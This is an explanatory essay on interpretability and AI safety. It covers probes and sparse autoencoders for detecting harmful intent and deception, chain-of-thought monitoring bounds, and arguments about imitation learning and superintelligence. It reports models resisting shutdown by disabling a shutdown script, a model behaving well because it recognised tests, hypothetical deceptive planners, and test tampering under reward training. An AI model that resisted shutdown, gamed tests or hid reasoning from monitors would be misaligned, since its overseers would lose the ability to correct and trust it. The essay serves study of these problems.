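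In reply, MIRI's 2013 article suggests investing disproportionately in transparent methods and in making opaque ones more transparent, so that safety advances faster than capability. Muehlhauser calls this differential technological development. It makes sense as long as interpretability contributes much more to safety than to capability. So far its contribution to capability seems small. Language models went from failing at simple sums to solving research-level mathematics while people understood only fragments of what the models had learned.

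The balance could change if interpretability became much more successful. Anyone who passed Lillicrap and Kording's test by writing a large network's weights directly would also have a new way to build capable systems. Capability researchers can benefit from an incomplete explanation sooner than safety researchers can, because they need only a good idea for a new design, which they can test by running it. A developer who relies on an explanation to rule out a catastrophe needs to know that it omits nothing dangerous.

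## The view that understanding is partial evidence, to be used with testing

An explanation that may omit something dangerous can still be useful, as long as nobody relies on it alone. Neel Nanda, who runs a Google DeepMind team that tries to recover learned algorithms, used to think that only interpretability could reliably show whether an advanced AI system was deceiving people. He gives up this belief in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He does not expect current research on models' internals or behaviour to produce a highly reliable safeguard against systems far more intelligent than people. He uses "highly reliable" to mean roughly a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe.

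Nanda accepts the common objection to behavioural testing, that a clever enough deceptive system can give examiners the answers they want. But he thinks people who raise it often hold interpretability to a lower standard. Interpretability researchers have no known correct explanations to check theirs against, and their tools miss things. A network seems to contain a long tail of half-learned rules and special cases as well as clean mechanisms. A capable system might also learn to arrange its computation so that a particular tool cannot read it.

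In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda described an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave train directions to Rome when asked how to reach the tower, so the edit seemed to have replaced the old fact. But if a user wrote "I love the Eiffel Tower" and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model would also answer Rome. Nanda thinks such an edit can suppress the old fact without deleting it. The difference matters to a developer who wants to publish a model without its knowledge of biological weapons, because suppressed knowledge is much easier to recover than deleted knowledge.

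Behavioural evidence, including a model's written reasoning, can mislead too. Nanda told Wiblin about research in which models answered yes-or-no questions comparing two things, such as the atomic numbers of magnesium and aluminium, and then the same questions with the order swapped. The models sometimes said yes both times and chose facts to support each answer, without mentioning the order.

Since these failures have different causes, Nanda wants developers to use both kinds of evidence. An interpretability tool that is no more accurate than a behavioural test still helps if it misses different cases. One reason to expect this, according to a commenter under his post, is that AI companies work hard to make their products sound friendly, so a commercial model's outputs may reveal less about it than its internal activity does.

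A developer might monitor a model's internal activity in every conversation with a detector that takes little compute, and have another AI model read the written reasoning whenever the detector flags something. Researchers could also use internal activity to form hypotheses about why a model did something strange, then check them in other ways. Nanda told Wiblin that finding deceptive AI "mediumly reliably" would be incredibly helpful.

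Another commenter suggested, more ambitiously, that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part, leaving out any deception in the rest. Nanda replied that this might work under a stricter definition of understanding than the current one, but that many individually sensible rules could still combine into something nobody expects. The proposal is also a long way off. A third commenter estimated that the best existing explanations cover no more than 20 to 50 per cent of the small parts of a model they address.

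### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The cheap detector in this plan would probably be a linear probe. From a layer's activity *h*, the probe computes a score:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

Researchers label examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and a program adjusts *w* and *b* until the harmful ones score above zero and the harmless ones below. For example, if *w* is (1.5, 0.5) and *b* is −1, a request that produces activity of (2, −1) scores 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the probe flags it.

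A sparse autoencoder, the tool behind the dictionaries of features in the previous section, needs no labels. It rebuilds the activity by adding up features:

*ĥ* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *c*

Each *d* is the direction of one feature, each *f* is how strongly that feature is active, and *c* is a constant. Training reduces the difference between *ĥ* and *h* while penalizing active features, so most of the *f*s are zero at any moment. A larger penalty makes the description simpler but makes *ĥ* a less accurate copy of *h*. Without labels, researchers may discover features they had not thought to look for, but they may also miss the one they want.

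Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and other members of the team reported a comparison of sparse autoencoders with linear probes at recognising harmful requests, a task that anyone can score without referring to interpretability. They used Google's Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights, and 4,046 training examples. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, and some of the harmless ones only asked how many words a harmful text contained.

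The main test used 3,850 examples from other sources, with new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating text in capitals. The team expected the autoencoder to do well here. A probe can use any pattern in the activity, including accidental ones that hold only for the training examples. A detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick these up.

The linear probe instead did better on the new set. Given a harmful and a harmless request from that set, it scored the harmful one higher about 99.9 per cent of the time. No single autoencoder feature could properly separate even the training examples. A detector combining about 20 features could, and it also handled new examples of the same kinds, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Further training on chat conversations closed only about half the gap between the autoencoder and the probe.

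Part of the problem is that the autoencoder's copy loses information. When the researchers trained a probe on *ĥ* instead of *h*, it ranked unfamiliar pairs correctly 4 to 5 percentage points less often. They also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few features, even in a perfect dictionary.

The autoencoder did help the team find a flaw in the data. Early in the project, one of the best features for telling the two groups apart seemed to respond to question marks, because only the harmless examples included questions. The team removed this accidental clue, which presumably improved the probe too, so the comparison slightly understates the autoencoder's contribution.

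In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried combining the two tools. Autoencoders occasionally did best on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. The researchers could also find accidental clues like the question marks without an autoencoder. These results count against assuming that two methods make usefully different errors just because they work differently. But all these methods use the same internal activity, so the experiment does not show whether internal evidence adds anything to behavioural tests.

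In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. The autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of those features. The figure may be different for real networks, whose true features nobody knows, but it is a reason to doubt that any existing dictionary of features is nearly complete.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

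Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give autoencoders lower priority. By December 2025, when it published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team had given up complete reverse engineering as its main aim. Years of work had brought less progress than the team had hoped. The errors in autoencoders' reconstructions showed no sign of disappearing. Newer models were also harder to study because they reasoned at length and used tools over many steps.

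The team also saw new opportunities, because models had begun to do things that safety researchers had only imagined. It now recommends that each project show progress on a proxy task, a measurable problem that stands in for a future one. In one such task, some researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and others try to discover it. The team advises starting with the simplest method, even if that means only talking to the model.

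This was enough in one investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was solving maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction had priority. When the researchers wrote that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. This explanation may not cover every model, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with such an instruction.

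Examining the model's internals was more useful with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved in none of Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction linked to this recognition from its internal activity, it misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time, though the edit itself could have caused some of the misbehaviour. They found the direction by comparing just two prompts, and autoencoders did no better.

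One commenter objects that nobody can plan important discoveries in this way. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially if they had considered only work likely to produce results within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability requires more resources than purely behavioural methods, so if researchers judge it by the same scores, projects that score well will survive instead of those that produce understanding.

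The team concedes that undirected research may lead to the most important insights and thinks some people should do it, but believes it already attracts more researchers than its value justifies. The objection about scores is harder to answer. The team warns that a lie detector could get a perfect benchmark score by catching only models that write "I should lie now", and still miss real strategic deception. The hidden-goal task is less vulnerable to this because succeeding requires learning something about the model, although a goal that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that arose on its own.

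### The harsher critics

In 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published a more sweeping criticism, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. It began as a response to Nanda's list of 20 ways interpretability might help. Segerie rejected most of them. He thought whatever safety researchers wanted to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it.

Segerie observed that interpretability usually explained discoveries people had already made by other means. For example, researchers measured language models' errors during training and found that the models suddenly learn to repeat earlier patterns. Interpretability research then linked this to induction heads. He also expected that if DeepMind ever discovered deception in a language model, ordinary prompting would probably play a large part in the discovery.

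The investigation of Gemini supports Nanda. The Sonnet 4.5 case goes against his general rule, because behavioural tests had missed the misbehaviour. But the edit revealed it only when researchers ran another behavioural test. That fits Nanda's overall view better than the claim that researchers need only look inside a model or the claim that they never need to.

Segerie's objection to cataloguing features is less dated. A feature that responds to pictures of guns may show only that a model can recognise a gun. He argued that the dangerous properties are high-level abilities, such as hacking, that no single feature represents. Defenders of cataloguing can reply that they would instead monitor a feature for the intention to carry out a harmful plan, as Grosse proposed. This reply assumes that the model has such a feature and that researchers can identify it.

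Segerie also quotes the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who points out that a deceptive model may not be thinking about deception when somebody inspects it. Just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for a jungle, a model may have no plan for seizing power until it gets the chance. Inspecting the model before release would then find no such plan. A probe that runs while people use the model might catch the plan when it forms, but the developers would have to react before the model acted on it.

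Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a more basic objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They think neural networks, like brains or the weather, are complex systems that people cannot usefully explain by starting from the smallest parts. A model may take up terabytes of storage, and like Lillicrap and Kording, they doubt that an explanation simple enough for people to grasp could cover it. They prefer to work from the top down, finding patterns across a model's activity that correspond to properties such as honesty and then measuring or changing those patterns.

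An earlier DeepMind experiment illustrates their concern. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Tom Lieberum and colleagues studied how the language model Chinchilla picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. They found a small group of the model's parts that mattered for this task, and they could partly explain what those parts did. The explanation worked less well when the answers were labelled with random letters instead of A to D.

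People who still want full explanations can point to the simpler circuits that Gao's team has found in small models. But Hendrycks and Hiscott argue mainly about how to study internals, not whether to. The probe for harmful intent is close to what they recommend, so its success supports them. Nanda says his doubts apply to their approach too. When a commenter mentioned a probe that detected strategic deception with 95 to 99 per cent accuracy, Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes exceeded 99 per cent on unfamiliar cases in new generations of models.

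The comparison with weather also has a weakness. Forecasters can trust a method because they have checked its predictions against the next day's weather thousands of times. Nobody has a similar record of how often highly capable AI systems betray their users.

### Drugs that worked before anyone knew how

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London uses examples from medicine to argue that people can know something is reliable without knowing how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before researchers worked out how it acts, and researchers still do not fully know why lithium stabilises mood. London concludes that hospitals should judge AI systems for diagnosis and treatment mainly by carefully testing their accuracy, and should not insist on an explanation of how they work.

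A trial can provide good evidence that a severe reaction to a drug is rare, even if doctors know nothing about the drug's chemistry. Suppose the reaction occurs in one patient in 1,000. The chance that none of 3,000 randomly chosen patients would have it is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If none of them does, doctors can be fairly confident that the reaction is rarer than one in 1,000.

London also warns that a convincing explanation can be wrong. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats, because patients with extra heartbeats were more likely to die. In 1991 Debra Echt, Philip Liebson and colleagues published the results of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which had tested two of these drugs. Of the 755 patients who took them, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats as expected but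 increased deaths. An AI developer who suppresses a feature linked to deception could make a similar mistake by checking only whether the feature is still active.

Other philosophers think trials need support from knowledge of mechanisms. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that to establish a causal claim, scientists need evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect and evidence of a mechanism that connects them. A hidden third factor may produce a correlation, and other mechanisms may cancel out the effects of a known one.

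Ignaz Semmelweis's work in a Vienna maternity clinic shows why this requirement is appealing and how it can cause harm. In April 1847, about 18 per cent of the mothers died. Semmelweis then made the doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and by June the figure was about 2 per cent. Many doctors still rejected his conclusion, partly because he could not explain it in a way they accepted. They were asking for the second kind of evidence, but mothers kept dying of an infection that handwashing could have prevented.

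Aspirin seems to be a counterexample to the Russo–Williamson thesis, since people knew that it relieved pain before they knew its mechanism. Phyllis Illari's *Mechanistic Evidence* (2011) suggests that it is not one, because the two kinds of evidence differ in what they are evidence of and need not come from separate studies. A trial that rules out chance and bias may therefore also be good evidence that some mechanism exists, even if nobody can describe it. On this reading, London's view is compatible with the thesis, and a developer could in principle establish that an AI system is reliable without a mechanism-level explanation of its learned algorithm.

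### Where the comparison with medicine fails

London was writing about systems that do a narrow job, such as reading scans, and hospitals can test these systems on patients much like those they will treat. The argument is weaker for a general model that might work against its users, because such a model, unlike a drug, may detect that it is being tested and behave better until the test is over.

Testing has a sampling problem even if the model cannot recognise tests. The calculation about the 3,000 patients works only if they resemble the people who will take the drug. If a developer drew 3,000 conversations at random from a model's actual use and found no serious harm in any of them, the same conclusion would follow for similar conversations. It would not follow if the developer had written the test conversations, and it would not cover criminals who try thousands of requests until one works.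 It would also no longer hold once the developer gave the model new tools or trained a new version. For a model that handles 10 million conversations a day, a rate of one in 1,000 would still mean 10,000 harmful conversations a day.

Medical trials also use imperfect samples, since they often exclude very old or pregnant patients. Knowing how a drug works can help doctors judge whether a trial's result applies to people or circumstances the trial did not cover. For example, grapefruit juice blocks an enzyme in the gut that breaks down many medicines, so some of them reach the blood in much larger amounts. Once pharmacologists understood this, they could warn patients about other medicines that the same enzyme breaks down, without first testing each one with grapefruit.

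AI developers need this sort of knowledge even more than doctors do, because their systems are continually used in situations that no test covered. A probe can detect harmful intent without showing what produces it or when it will next appear. An explanation of the learned algorithm might show both, but no one yet understands deception in a large model as well as pharmacologists understand that enzyme.

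## Does knowing the procedure limit what the system can do?

People can sometimes be sure of a bound on a system, meaning a limit it cannot exceed whatever its weights are, without understanding its learned algorithm. For example, they can be sure that the chess engine will make only legal moves. A known procedure justifies reassurance only if there is a bound like this and it holds wherever people use the system.

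### Restricted outputs

A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so each move conveys about five bits (log₂ 35 ≈ 5.1). Over a 40-move game, a chess engine outputs about 205 bits, roughly as much as 26 typed characters. A better network or a faster computer changes which legal moves the engine picks but doesn't let it do anything besides make legal moves.

However, the bound covers only the moves, not what other machines do with them. If a club connects the engine to a heavy robot arm, the same output moves that arm close to a player's fingers.

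Cohen and Hutter make a similar point about plans in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. Suppose part of an AI system works out which keystrokes would get a batch of computers manufactured. That part only produces a list of keystrokes in memory, and no computers are made until another part sends the emails and spends the money. They also consider whether a calculation could affect the world before it finishes, for example by making the hardware misbehave. They think this is unlikely, because engineers work hard to prevent it and a program that had never encountered such an effect would have no reason to search for one.

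Restricting a language model to producing tokens rules out much less. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 500-token reply can carry nearly a kilobyte of information, enough for a short program that a connected computer can run. The text can also have effects through a person who reads it and acts on it.

### What a transformer can work out in one pass

Most large language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer updates the numbers at every token's position at the same time, drawing on the numbers at earlier positions. Computers can therefore process a long text in parallel. But the information passes through a fixed number of layers before the model answers, however long the text is.

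Imagine five numbered cups with a ball under cup 1, and a text that lists a long series of swaps. Swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3 moves the ball to position 3, but making the same swaps in the opposite order moves it to position 2. Tracking whether a light is on or off after a series of switch flips is much easier, because the order doesn't matter and one only has to check whether the number of flips is odd.

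A person would follow the cups one swap at a time. A parallel machine could combine neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, then combine those in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, but the model has a fixed number of layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) prove in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer that answers without first writing out intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of simple gates, which compute AND, OR and NOT or check whether enough of their inputs are 1. A longer input may need more gates, but not more layers. The proof replaces each operation in the transformer with a small circuit that has a fixed number of layers. Since the transformer also has a fixed number of layers,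 so does the whole circuit.

Tracking five cups is probably outside TC⁰. It is one of the hardest problems in a larger class, NC¹, and *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) notes that any other tracking task in this family can be converted into it. A known method of fixed depth can track four cups. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that following a chess game is as hard as following five cups if the text gives only each move's starting and finishing squares.

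The result depends on several assumptions:

- The model has a fixed number of layers, and the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.
- TC⁰ really is smaller than NC¹. Most specialists believe this, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that TC⁰ might even contain every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.
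- The list of swaps may be as long as one likes, and the model must be right every time. A real model may do perfectly well on short lists.
- The model writes nothing before it answers.

### What written working adds

The last assumption matters most, because the program running a language model feeds each output token back in before the next pass. A transformer can therefore write down the arrangement of the cups after every swap. Each new line depends only on the previous line and the next swap, which one pass can handle.

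In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much this helps for an input of length *n*. The last row comes from other research that Kolaitis and Sengupta summarise.

| Steps of written working | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most the problems that need only about log *n* memory |
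| About *n* | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the five cups |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that computers can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything that any computer can compute |

In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step, including what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the recorded moves, finds the last time the machine was in that position, and retrieves what it wrote there.

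This part of the work uses a slightly idealised transformer and proves only that suitable weights exist. Training may never produce them. Merrill and Sabharwal add that a polynomial number of passes through a large model probably takes too much computation to be practical. For an input of 100,000 tokens, *n*³ steps would require 10¹⁵ passes.

The limit on a single pass is firmer, because it holds for every set of weights. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan et al., 2026) tested this limit on a version of the cups problem with 60 possible arrangements. Small transformers trained to write out the running result answered correctly at every list length from 8 to 128. When the researchers erased the written working before the answer, accuracy fell to chance, or one in 60. Three kinds of reinforcement learning made no difference, since training can change what a model writes but not how much it can compute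 in one pass. Without written working, models with more layers handled longer lists before failing.

He and colleagues also erased the written working of openly available models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the working did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its tokens reduced it as much as erasing the working did. Nobody knows how well a single pass could do on these problems, so some of the drop may have another cause. For example, the models may have learned to rely on the working that was erased.

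### A bound on unwritten reasoning

Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit on what a transformer can solve, but the limit on a single pass may help people supervise it. A model that needs a long chain of reasoning must write some of it down, where people have a chance to read it.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculate how long a chain of elementary operations can be between one readable token and the next. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, the chain has at most this many steps, where *T* is the length of the text in tokens:

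11,322 + 20 × log₂ *T*

At the model's maximum length of 131,072 tokens, this comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps.

The calculation depends on which tokens count as readable. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) count a token as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand. Developers also must not have added new symbols that people can't understand, or rebuilt the model to treat its tokens as some other kind of data. Under this definition, a developer can work out the bound before training starts, and ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change it. But Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that this training may make the written reasoning harder to understand. The bound would then still hold but be less useful.

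A new architecture can raise the bound greatly. Some designs feed a model's internal activity back into it without first turning it into tokens, so a chain of unreadable steps can continue through a whole text. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, drafts many tokens together and revises them over several rounds. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its bound is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if people cannot read the intermediate drafts, but only 1.1 times if they can.

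We also can't infer much about a model's capability from a low bound. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the depth of the company's leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, this bound hardly changed while the models became far more capable. A short chain of steps can also do a lot when each step involves billions of operations in parallel. For example, a person recognises a face in a fraction of a second, which is enough time for at most about a hundred neurons to fire one after another.

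### Would a perfect imitator be safe?

Other limits come from what a system learns to do. Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced learner trained only to imitate people would probably not take control of humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had it. A learner that did both would be easy to tell apart from a person, so it would be a poor imitator, and an advanced learner is likely to be a good one.

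Hutter is not generally relaxed about AI. He and Cohen had earlier argued that an ideal reward-maximising agent might seize control of its reward. They see imitation as a different case, and reply to six arguments that it is dangerous too, which they restate in their own words:

- David Krueger suggested that "achieve this goal optimally" is a simpler rule than "achieve it as a person would", so a learner might adopt it. Cohen and Hutter reply that the learner has to fit all its data, and that even very thorough human work looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure of a result.
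- Yudkowsky argued that good prediction needs some internal part that decides what to think about, and that this part would seek power in order to predict better. They answer that its choices have only ever affected the calculation it belongs to, so it would have no reason to believe they could affect anything else.
- Yudkowsky also argued that a learner that imitates human planning must be able to plan. They accept this, but reply that working out a plan does not carry it out.
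- Branwen imagined a model that comes to believe it is a character in a story about an AI takeover. They reply that the human authors it imitates do not know how to take over the world, so their stories contain no plan that would work.
- Paul Christiano considered a learner that explains its data as the work of distant intelligent beings, who will later slip in a harmful "prediction". They think a simpler explanation that leaves out the beings will always fit as well.
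- Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a network in which a hidden planner behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own aims later. Cohen and Hutter argue that a planner that always approves the right answer contributes nothing, so training would wear it away. They admit that this depends on the network's design and is not a knockdown argument.

The replies are strongest against stories in which imitation breaks down for no clear reason. A perfect imitation could still be dangerous. Many ambitious people have wanted far more power than they got, and they often failed because they lacked the means. A million fast copies of a convincing imitation of a dictator might together achieve something no dictator could, even if each copy did only what the dictator would have done. Cohen and Hutter could reply that even a dictator would probably not want everyone dead, but permanent rule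 by such a system would also be a catastrophe. So would many lesser crimes that people commit and that a good imitator could copy.

Cohen and Hutter do not extend their conclusion to reinforcement learning. They write that the risk from imitators "stands in stark contrast" to the risk from agents trained to be as competent as possible over the long term, and they want regulators to restrict the spread of such agents. Developers first train commercial language models to imitate human text, then train them to earn rewards. Suppose an imitator tampers with the tests in one programming task in 1,000, as a few human programmers might, and each round of further training doubles the odds because tampering earns a better score. After ten rounds, it would tamper with the tests in about half of its tasks.

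Extra computation can have a similar effect without any training. If a program draws 1,000 answers from the original imitator and keeps the one with the best test results, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one involves tampering (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If tampering produces the best results, the program will keep an answer that a person doing the task once would hardly ever have produced, even though every answer came from a faithful imitator.

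### Does complexity rule out superintelligence?

Some people argue on mathematical grounds that no computer could get very far ahead of people, because many problems become much harder as they grow. Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* sets out this argument and replies to it.

In the writer Ramez Naam's version of the argument, the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can solve a design problem twice as hard, so it can design a mind √2 times as intelligent as the team. That new mind is about 70 per cent as intelligent as the AI that designed it, and progress soon stops. Branwen points out that the first AI could do better by copying itself. Naam's model also assumes a fixed amount of computation, but an AI might get more.

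Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued that some mathematical problems will always be hard or impossible for computers, so mathematicians who work on them need not fear for their jobs. He mentioned chess and Go as games that computers had mastered. Branwen replies that these games are computationally hard in the same way, so this kind of hardness does not protect mathematicians' jobs.

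Branwen rejects every step of the full argument, which is that most important tasks are of this hard kind, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, gains only slightly more from doing so, and has little long-term effect on the world.

Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern finding exact answers in the worst case. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is a standard example. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible trips. But by 2007 researchers had found a trip through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible, which is close enough for planning deliveries.

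How much a faster machine helps depends on the problem. If the work doubles with each extra item, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only ten more items. If the work grows with the square of the number of items, it can handle about 32 times as many.

Small advantages can also add up. In Branwen's example, the chess program Komodo had a rating 476 points above Magnus Carlsen's best, so its expected score is 94 per cent in each game. If that were its chance of winning each game, with no draws, it would win 99.8 per cent of best-of-five matches.

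The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes, adds that limits on computation probably apply to brains as well. Machines could overtake people without solving hard problems perfectly if their rough methods were better than ours. Branwen's reply shows that complexity theory alone cannot rule out superintelligence, because a limit shared by people and machines does not determine how far apart they may be below it. The reply does not prove that superintelligence is possible or near.

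Computational complexity sets some limits that people rely on every day. A computer that tried 10²¹ keys a second would need about 11 billion years to try every 128-bit encryption key. But an attacker may not need to find the key this way. Branwen describes how the US National Security Agency got around encryption by tampering with computers in the post, tapping cables between data centres and exploiting software faults. An AI system that could never break a cipher might still steal the message before anyone encrypted it.

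### A test for arguments from mechanism

A sound argument that a system is safe because of how it works should name a bound, something the system cannot do or will almost never do. "It only predicts the next token" commits the redescription fallacy because it names no bound. The bound should also rule out the harm that people fear. A cipher that is hard to break, for example, does not prevent someone from stealing the message by other means. The bound should still hold when someone gives the system more computation, connects it to tools or trains it further.

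| Bound | More computation | Tools | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chess engine makes only legal moves | Holds | Holds for the moves, but not for what a connected machine does with them | Holds while the code that checks the moves stays the same |
| A transformer that answers at once solves only problems in TC⁰ | Holds for extra width, but written working removes it | Fails if the model can call an ordinary program | Holds |
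| An imitator does only what a person would do | Can fail if a program picks the best of many answers | Uncertain, because tools and copies give it means that no person had | Can fail under reinforcement learning |
| No computer can try every 128-bit key in a useful time | Holds for any realistic increase | Holds, but tools offer ways around it | Holds |

A bound that fails one of these checks may still be useful to someone who controls the conditions. For example, a hospital might run a fixed model on an isolated computer and let it output only one of ten diagnoses. The hospital can rely on that restriction as long as nobody changes the setup, though the diagnosis may still be wrong.

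## Does an account of the internals predict behaviour?

A hospital that restricts a model to ten diagnoses knows that the next patient will get one of them, but not which one. Testing can show how often the model is right. To predict a particular answer, or a kind of mistake that no test has revealed, someone would need an explanation of the algorithm the model learned that also holds for patients the model has never seen. Researchers have come closest to such explanations in networks far smaller than any commercial model.

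### Addition on a clock face

The best-understood case is a small transformer that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, so the answer is 37. There are 12,769 possible sums, and Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained the network on 30 per cent of them. At first it memorised these and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got almost all of the other sums right.

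The researchers then worked out the learned algorithm from the weights. The network treats each number as a position on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, and adds the angles:

1. It represents the number *a* by the cosine and sine of the angle *w*ₖ*a*, where *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113. The value of *k* determines how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. The network uses five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
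2. It combines the cosines and sines of the two numbers to get those of their sum, using identities from school trigonometry such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.
3. It gives every possible answer *c* a score and outputs the one with the highest score. If αₖ is the weight the network gives to each *k*, the score is approximately:

score(*c*) = Σₖ αₖ cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*))

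A cosine is never more than 1, and it equals 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. For 100 + 50 and the answer 37, *a* + *b* − *c* is 113. The angle is then *k* full turns, so all five cosines equal 1. If the five have equal weight, 37 scores 5 and 38 scores about −2.

The network needs several values of *k* because with only one, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. Using *k* = 14 alone, the wrong answer 45 would score 0.998 and the right answer 1. With all five values, 45 scores about 1.4 and the right answer scores 5.

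This formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. When the researchers replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the error on unseen sums became even smaller. Removing the five values of *k* reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing everything else improved it slightly.

The network's accuracy on unseen sums rises suddenly, but Nanda and colleagues used their explanation to show that the mechanism behind it had been forming gradually for thousands of passes. Testing the network's answers had not revealed this. The finding suggests that people might anticipate some sudden abilities by monitoring a model's internals. However, the researchers measured the mechanism's growth using the five values of *k*, which they knew only because they had already examined the finished network. They acknowledge that they could not have predicted when the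 rise would come. There are also only 12,769 possible sums, so people can find out what this network will answer by testing it on every one, without an explanation.

### A similar network with a different algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add numbers modulo 59. A standard transformer learned the method above, which they call the Clock. Another network, whose attention they held constant, learned a different method, which they call the Pizza.

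The Pizza network finds the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 12 and 1, 11 and 2, and 10 and 3 all add up to 1, and their halfway points all lie on one line through the centre. The network can therefore get the answer from the line that the halfway point is on.

Unlike the Clock, this method has trouble with numbers that are opposite each other. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their halfway point at the centre, so the halfway point doesn't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. The Pizza's formula multiplies each score by |cos(*w*ₖ(*a* − *b*)/2)|, which falls to about 0.03 for the most nearly opposite pairs.

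Someone who knows this can predict which sums the network is most likely to get wrong. To check, the researchers reduced the Pizza network to a single circle. It got only 32.8 per cent of sums right. At certain differences between *a* and *b* it got none right, as the formula implies. With three circles it got 91.4 per cent right, because each circle made up for some of the others' weak spots. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference between *a* and *b*.

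The Clock formula was the wrong explanation of the Pizza network, but it still fitted fairly well. In each isolated circle, it accounted for about 75 per cent of the variation in the scores, compared with 99 per cent for the Pizza formula. A researcher who had tried only the Clock formula might have taken the unexplained quarter for noise.

Small changes to the architecture or the starting weights could switch a network from one algorithm to the other, even when the task and training data stayed the same. Knowing the task and data was therefore not enough to tell which algorithm a network had learned. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that such networks share a single algorithm when it is described abstractly enough. But a description that fits both networks may leave out a weakness that only one of them has.

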